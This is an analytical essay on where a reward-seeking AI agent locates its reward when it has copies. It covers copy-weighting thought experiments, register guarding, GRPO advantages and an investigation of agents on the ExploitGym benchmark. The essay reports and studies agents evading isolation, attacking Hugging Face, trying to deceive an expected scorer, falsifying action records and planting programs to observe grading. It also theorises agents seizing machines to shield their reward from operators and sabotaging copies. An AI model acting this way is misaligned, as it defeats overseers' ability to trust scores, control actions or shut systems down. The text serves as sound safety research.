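An agent that cannot alter its own register may be able to start programs elsewhere. Suppose register 1 will show 0 for the next minute, and the agent has access to nine spare machines whose registers it can hold at 1. It starts a copy of itself on each. Orseau's copy-centred agent gives each of the ten programs a weight of 0.1, so its immediate expected reward rises from 0 to 9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.9. With 99 spare machines it would be 0.99. The hall is as hot as before, and register 1 still shows 0, so a slot-centred agent on machine 1 would gain nothing.

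A copy-centred agent that gains reward in this way has to keep the copies running, so it needs to hold on to the extra machines. If a program on an ordinary machine can expect a reward of 0.5 a minute after the first minute, and the discount factor is 0.9, its future is worth 4.5. An agent that makes no copies gets 0 now and 4.5 later. If it makes nine copies that the spare machines erase after a minute, it gets 0.9 now but only a tenth of the 4.5, for a total of 1.35. If the nine copies run indefinitely with their registers at 1, the total is 9.45.

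*The Anthropic Trilemma* (Yudkowsky, 2009) describes a more extreme version in which the copies are temporary. You are a computer program, and you buy a lottery ticket with a one in a billion chance of winning. You suspend yourself before the draw. If the ticket wins, your computer wakes a trillion copies of you for ten seconds, long enough to see the result, and then merges them back into one. If it loses, you wake up as usual. If every copy counts fully, the experience of winning outweighs the experience of losing by about a thousand to one. You should then expect to see that you have won, even though the draw was fair.

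Yudkowsky is reluctant to accept this, but finds the alternatives hard to accept too. Bostrom suggested to him that you should expect to have won after five seconds and to have lost after fifteen. That breaks the ordinary rules of probability, because someone who has won at five seconds will still have won at fifteen. One could deny that there is any fact about which future person will be you, but then selfish concern for the future makes no sense. One could also deny that identical copies add weight. Yudkowsky replies that the copies need not be identical, since each could look at a slightly different scene and forget the difference before merging.

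Yudkowsky's remaining option is a rule that conserves weight. In quantum mechanics, total weight stays the same when branches split or merge. Under such a rule, a trillion copies of the winner would share the original one-in-a-billion weight, and the trick would fail. Yudkowsky doesn't see why copies on ordinary computers should obey it. *Eliezer's Anthropic Trilemma* describes a similar rule, in which your future follows a single branch at every split, with an equal chance for each copy when the split is a copying event. A designer can write this rule into a value function, as Orseau did.

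If copying conserves an agent's total weight, the lottery trick fails, but the agent can still gain by copying itself onto the nine spare machines. In the lottery, the copying happens after the draw, so the copies can only divide the weight that the odds of winning have already fixed. In the plant, the agent copies itself with certainty, and nine tenths of its weight moves from a machine that will show 0 to machines that will show 1. A commenter under *The Anthropic Trilemma* raises the same problem with a person who is due to be tortured in an hour. Equal weights imply that she should make as many copies of herself as possible, as long as none of the copies will be tortured.

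| How the agent weights copies | Lottery trick | Nine spare machines |
|---|---|---|
| Every copy adds its full weight | Works | Works |
| Copies share the original's weight equally | Fails | Works, worth 0.9 |
| The original keeps half the weight | Fails | Works, worth at most 0.5 |
| Only the best-rewarded copy counts | Fails | Works with a single spare machine |
| Only the original machine counts | Fails | Fails |

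(In the last row, the lottery's original machine is the one that held the suspended program.)

Another commenter points out that selfish copies gain nothing from the lottery if they have to divide the prize, because a trillion winners would get a trillionth each. *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* also considers what the copies would get, and tests its author's preferences with trades, finding that he would not give up a chocolate bar now for one of his copies to get two if he won. These replies help less with reward registers, because a prize is limited, while setting one register to 1 takes nothing away from another.

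The commenter who raised the torture case concluded that agents that can copy and merge should not base decisions on probabilities of future experiences. He preferred updateless decision theory, which doesn't use them. But he found no obvious way to translate preferences about one's own experiences into that theory, and twelve years later he wrote that he knew of no significant progress. The signal hypothesis is also hard to translate, because it is a belief about what the agent itself will receive.

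### What it takes to protect the reward

Changing a register does little for a far-sighted agent if somebody changes it back. In the interview, Cohen's hosts suggest that an agent could hack its own memory more easily than it could take over the world. He replies that it would need to do both, since otherwise people would notice and shut it down. Ring and Orseau reach a similar conclusion using a model in which the world can rewrite the agent's code. In a simple case where the only possible replacement is a program that always sets the reward to 0, they argue that the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent that aims only to preserve its code.

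Cohen and colleagues argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would have an incentive to control how its reward is provided. According to *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, such an agent would want to use all available energy to fortify its camera, leaving none for people to live on. Thorstad (2024) challenges a range of formal theorems of this kind in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*.

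Copies of the reward register can change how much protection an agent wants. Suppose 1,024 registers at separate sites have been forced to 1. Each has a 10% chance of failing this year, and if it fails, the program that reads it loses the year's 525,600 units of reward. A guard, which is a package of locks, spare parts and backup power, cuts one register's chance of failing by a factor of ten. Guards draw on a shared power supply, so each one reduces every machine's reward by one unit.

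An agent that counts only register 1 buys five guards, because the fifth saves about 4.7 units and a sixth would save less than half a unit. An agent that counts the average of all the registers gets only 1/1,024 as much benefit from each guard, so it stops at two per register, but it needs two for every register.

| What the agent counts | Guards per register | Total guards |
|---|---|---|
| Register 1 only | 5 on register 1, none elsewhere | 5 |
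| The average of all 1,024 registers | 2 | 2,048 |
| Its own register, when every copy reasons causally | 5 | 5,120 |
| The best-rewarded copy | 0 | 0 |

Guarding all the copies takes about 400 times as many guards as guarding one, even though each register is less well protected. The total is highest when each copy protects its own register and ignores what its guards cost the others. Evidential agents in the same position would buy two guards each, because they would expect every purchase to be matched by 1,023 others, at a total cost of 1,024 units.

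An agent unaware of its copies at first behaves like a causal agent, buying guards because it expects each one to reduce its reward by only one unit. But each purchase coincides with a loss of 1,024 units, because its copies each buy a guard too. A learner that attributed the whole loss to its own purchase would come to behave like an evidential agent without finding out that it had copies. It would also underestimate the risk that the operator would notice and switch everything off.

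The zero in the last row depends on the registers failing independently. If they do, the chance that all 1,024 fail is 10^(−1,024), and guards are pointless. But if one operator can switch them all off, the agent has a reason to put copies where she can't reach them, and so to acquire machines instead of guards.

Some of these differences shrink when protection can be shared. If the machines stood in one building, a wall around it would protect them all with the resources needed to guard one, and an agent that counted the average would want about as much protection as one that counted only register 1. Cohen similarly expects two equally capable agents with separate rewards to cooperate, because most of what they would build, such as a system for deflecting comets, would protect both.

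But counting one slot doesn't always keep demands small. All the copies of a static slot-centred agent work for register 1, so the agent gains from making more of them and finding machines to run them on, even if the copies never receive any reward. A dynamic slot-centred agent has less reason to copy itself, because each copy that learned its slot number would start to work for its own register and compete for the same power.

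The comparison assumes that an agent loses something by adding guards. Cohen notes that people experience spending energy as bad, but that it is unclear how to build this into an agent. In his example, an agent would act to raise its chance of maximal reward for the next million years from 1 − 10^(−6) to 1 − 10^(−7) if it could. If the agents in the first three rows lost nothing by adding guards, they would never stop adding them, and the number of copies would affect only where they put them. By contrast, an agent that cares only about its next few rewards has little use for guards under any of these rules.

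## Where the reward number sits when a language model is trained in parallel

A language model in training usually doesn't see its reward, unlike the cooling plant's agent, which reads its register once a minute and can learn from the number. The company runs many instances of the model at once, and each instance works on a task and leaves a transcript of its reasoning, actions and answer. A separate program, the grader, scores each finished transcript. Training software then uses the scores to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and every instance in the next round runs on the adjusted weights.

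### Eight attempts at one task

One common way of turning scores into adjustments is group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024. The model attempts the same task several times, and the software compares each attempt with the rest of its group. If r_i is the score of attempt i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation,

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's scores. The update makes the words of a transcript more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, roughly in proportion to the advantage.

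Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and score 1, and the other six score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about 1.73, and each failure gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. Other numbers of successes give other values:

| Successes out of eight | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
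| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 1.29 | −0.77 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

An impossible task has no effect on the weights as long as all eight attempts fail. But if the grader wrongly passes one attempt, that attempt gets an advantage of 2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight.

The attempts begin as exact copies, with the same weights and the same prompt. They diverge within a few words because the software picks each word at random from the model's probabilities. Before the first word, an instance that succeeds at such tasks a quarter of the time has an expected score of 0.25. Its expected advantage is zero, because the eight advantages always add up to zero.

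### Four candidates for "my reward register"

For one instance of the model, "my reward register" could mean the place that stores its transcript's score. The software may copy this score to several machines, but every copy is the same number, so the copies create no more ambiguity than identical registers that receive the same signal.

"Reward register" could also mean the place that holds the advantage. The advantage depends on the scores of the other seven attempts in the group, so the same transcript with a score of 1 could get 1.73 in one group and 0.38 in another.

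A third candidate is the update to the shared weights. The update combines this attempt with the rest of its group and with groups working on other tasks, so no part of the new weights belongs to one attempt. The update affects every later instance equally.

When customers use the model, there is often no grader and no update, in which case the phrase refers to nothing. The company might still save a conversation and train on it later, and the instance cannot check whether this will happen.

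An instance would treat other copies differently depending on whether it maximised its score or its advantage. Suppose two of eight attempts have succeeded, and the instance that made one of them could help a third succeed. Its own score would stay at 1, but its advantage would fall from 1.73 to 1.29. Making the other successful attempt fail would raise its advantage to 2.65. An instance that maximised its own advantage would therefore sabotage its copies if it could. A copy-centred agent that maximised the average score of all eight would help them. If it used their average advantage instead, it would have nothing to maximise, because that average is always zero.

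A signal hypothesis could not easily track any of these numbers from inside one instance. The grader produces the score after the instance finishes writing, so the instance can't experiment and see what reward it gets. It has to rely on what earlier training built into its weights and on indirect evidence, such as the instructions or the result of a test it runs on its own code.

The score on the current transcript is the easiest of the four to track by these means. The transcript is already in the instance's context, so the instance needs no extra pointer, and it can often infer the grading rule from the task. To track its advantage, it would also have to estimate the scores of the seven other attempts, which it normally can't see. But if the attempts can't affect one another, whatever raises the score also raises the advantage, and ordinary training gives no evidence about which of the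 two the model is pursuing. An instance could hold beliefs about the weight update only if it had some information about how its developer trains it.

### Does training produce a model that wants reward?

All of this assumes that the model has some belief about reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that it need not. In his account, reward changes the model, but the trained model may care about something else entirely. Suppose someone trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While the AI does this, its computations are about rubbish and bins, so the update strengthens those computations. Turner concluded that this kind of training would not, by default, produce an agent that cares mainly about reward.

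GRPO fits his description well because the score doesn't exist while the model is writing. On this view, the model may hold something like the world-state hypothesis, or no hypothesis about reward at all, and the number of copies doesn't affect its goals.

The main reply is that when the grader gives a high score to bad work, the update strengthens whatever computations led to that work. A model that thinks about what the grader checks will find such cases more often than one that thinks only about the task. On an impossible task, only a transcript that fools the grader can get a positive advantage. Training can therefore strengthen thinking about the grader, even though the model never sees a reward number. Turner's argument doesn't exclude this, and how often it happens is an empirical question.

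Cohen's reply to similar critics was about agents that learn their task while acting. It applies less directly to a language model, because the model's weights usually stay fixed during an attempt. An instance can still learn about its grading from documents it reads during the attempt.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, monitored models' written reasoning to detect and catalogue cheating in its tests. In its *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), METR reported that the models knew users did not want them to cheat, and cheated anyway. This counts against the idea that they had merely misunderstood the task, but it doesn't establish that they valued a high score for its own sake. They might also have cheated out of a habit that training had strengthened.

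### The scorer in the Hugging Face attack

The largest body of evidence comes from July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. In this benchmark, an agent must use a specified vulnerability to break into software and retrieve a string called a flag. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

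In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files. They worked at OpenAI for six days on METR's behalf. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

An estimated 30 to 40% of ExploitGym's targets cannot be broken into through the specified vulnerability. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the benchmark's paper, and they expected a scorer to read their transcripts and fail anyone who had obtained the flag without using that vulnerability. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated, but they spent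 days looking for ways to deceive the scorer they expected.

To find out why agents joined the attack, Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 that joined in the busiest hour and tag their reasons. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
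| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping peers | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for around 60%, and solutions or transcripts for roughly 30%. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack seemed mainly about understanding the scorer. They did not check the tags in detail, and they warn that the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for their analysis, although some of the attackers ran on the same model.

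If the tags are roughly right, they are hard to reconcile with agents that cared only about the task. The scorer's source code would be very useful to an agent that wanted a passing score, but useless to one that wanted to break into the target by the specified route and had concluded that this was impossible.

However, wanting to pass is not necessarily the same as wanting reward. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, blames much of the behaviour on the benchmark, in which agents were told to hack, warned that other methods would fail, and in many cases given impossible tasks. Under those conditions, any agent trying to follow instructions could become preoccupied with the scorer. Another reader adds that the benchmark's public code does penalise flags obtained by an unintended route, so the agents' mistake was reasonable.

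The investigators couldn't determine which of the four candidates, if any, these agents were tracking, because they didn't study how the behaviour arose in training and had no access to the research model. None of the seven reasons concerns advantages or changes to the weights, so if the agents were tracking one of the candidates, it was probably the score on a transcript.

The agents worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, which a scorer with the full transcript could also have read. This suggests that training may have taught them what a grader looks at. Wijk and colleagues are unsure why the agents treated the two differently. One of their suggestions is that OpenAI tries not to train on models' reasoning, so the agents may have learned not to worry about scorers reading it.

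### Agents that gave up their own score

The agents could not observe their own scoring, because OpenAI's system shut each one down after it submitted. An agent called 49903 thought of leaving a small program behind before submitting, which would detect when the scorer read the flag and report back to the message board. An agent called URI23816B eventually used this method to send back the beginning of the command that ran the scorer, which gave the group evidence about grading that no single instance could have used.

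The agent that left the program gained nothing and risked its own result. When agent 49903 was about to submit, it had a more ambitious version ready. It estimated that this version would help in less than 5% of cases and had a greater than 10% chance of spoiling its submission, so it deleted the program, as an agent counting only its own score would do.

Others accepted the risk. Recruiters looked for agents that had little computing budget left, or that had already seen a calculated flag and so expected to fail. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated, then agreed after deciding that its "own utility" was "maybe already near zero".

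These sacrifices resemble the choices of a copy-centred agent, but the agents expect to lose little by making them. Suppose an agent gives itself a 1% chance of passing, and thinks an experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. If it agrees, it expects to lose 0.01 passes and the others to gain 3. It should agree if it values another agent's pass at more than 1/300 of its own. Accepting such an offer is therefore very weak evidence of how much weight it gives its copies.

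Agents also shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues noticed none that tried to benefit from others' work without contributing. Agents with the same task sometimes formed teams. If the members of a team had belonged to the same GRPO group, each success would have lowered the advantage of the other successful members. The cooperation is some evidence that the agents were not maximising their own advantage. But it may simply reflect training, since an OpenAI researcher told the investigators that agents had learned to collaborate in certain settings.

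The agents were fairly good at telling themselves apart. One had the same task as PHASEONE10841, the message board's founder, and chose a name that would distinguish the two. PHASEONE10841, whose own research was unfinished, sent it the notes. The agents still made mistakes, and after one accidentally posted under another's name, agents began to sign messages cryptographically. At least 19 published keys. An agent that knows which one it is can tell which transcript is its own, but it still has to decide whose score to work for.

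### Which copies a model calls itself

*The Artificial Self* (2026), a paper on identity in AI models, approaches the question by asking models what they prefer. The researchers described the model to itself in its system prompt, the operator's opening instructions. They then showed it seven descriptions and asked it to rate, on a five-point scale, how much it would like to switch to each. One identified the model with its weights and another with its character, meaning its lasting dispositions. The rest were controls, including a version of the weights description with contradictions added, which the models consistently rated lowest.

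*Incoherent AI identities can also be stable*, a follow-up by a different author, extended the test to six boundaries, including the single conversation, the weights, the collective of instances, the lineage of successive versions and the character. Five models gave 29,400 ratings in 4,200 trials. Every coherent description got a higher average rating than its contradictory counterpart. But when a contradictory description was already in the system prompt, it got the highest average rating in 36 of 48 set-ups. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 account for most of this effect, and the averages have no error bars.

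Some of the boundaries correspond to candidates for the reward register. A model that identifies with one conversation might care about the score on that transcript, and a model that identifies with the collective might care about the scores of all its copies. The collective was unpopular, and its coherent description scored lower on average than a self-contradictory description of the character.

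These ratings suggest that an operator can change a model's stated boundary by editing a prompt, but they don't show whose score the model would try to raise. A model could identify with its weights and still work only for the current transcript, or identify with one conversation and still help its copies. *The Artificial Self* also reports that assigning a different boundary can change a model's behaviour as much as assigning a different goal. If the boundary also determines which scores count, an operator could redirect a reward-seeking model without changing any score. But the models that gave these ratings had nothing to gain or lose by their answers.

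### An experiment on whose score counts

No published experiment appears to have tested how a trained model locates its own reward among copies. One could do so by offering it trades between its score and theirs. Suppose the grader gives scores between 0 and 1, and the trainer subtracts the group's mean but, to keep the arithmetic simple, does not divide by the standard deviation. One instance in a group of eight gets three offers:

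- It can give up 0.1 of its score to add 0.4 to another attempt's score.
- It can give up 0.05 to take 0.8 off another attempt's score.
- It can replace a correct answer with a wrong one that the grader scores 0.1 higher.

| What the model maximises | Raise another's score | Lower another's score | Submit the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own score | Refuse | Refuse | Accept |
| Its own score minus the group's mean | Refuse | Accept | Accept |
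| The group's average score | Accept | Refuse | Accept |
| Correct answers | No preference | No preference | Refuse |

A model that compares itself with the group gains from the second offer because the group mean falls by 0.85/8, or about 0.106, which is more than the 0.05 the model gives up. Only one attempt in each group should get the offers, and the experimenters should tell the model this. Otherwise, a model that expected its copies to choose as it does might accept the first offer to raise its own score.

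To find out whether the choices come from training, the experimenters could train two versions of the model from the same starting weights, one on each attempt's own score and the other on the average score of the attempt's group. Attempts within a group would always tie in the second version, so the software would compare groups instead. The training tasks would have to let attempts help or hinder one another, or both versions would learn the same behaviour. The offers would need to take a form that appeared in neither version's training, and their outcomes should not be used to update the weights.

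If the version with pooled scores accepted the first offer much more often, that would be evidence that training can teach a model which copies' scores to count. If both versions made similar choices, those choices would more likely come from something they shared, such as human writing about fairness. The experimenters could then repeat the offers, describing the model's identity as either the conversation or the collective, to see whether the description affects its choices.

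A version that always helped its copies might have learned only a habit of helping. To check, the experimenters could tell it that no grader will score the attempt and that the offers would change only an unused number. A version that was tracking scores should then stop giving anything up to change that number, provided it believed what it was told.
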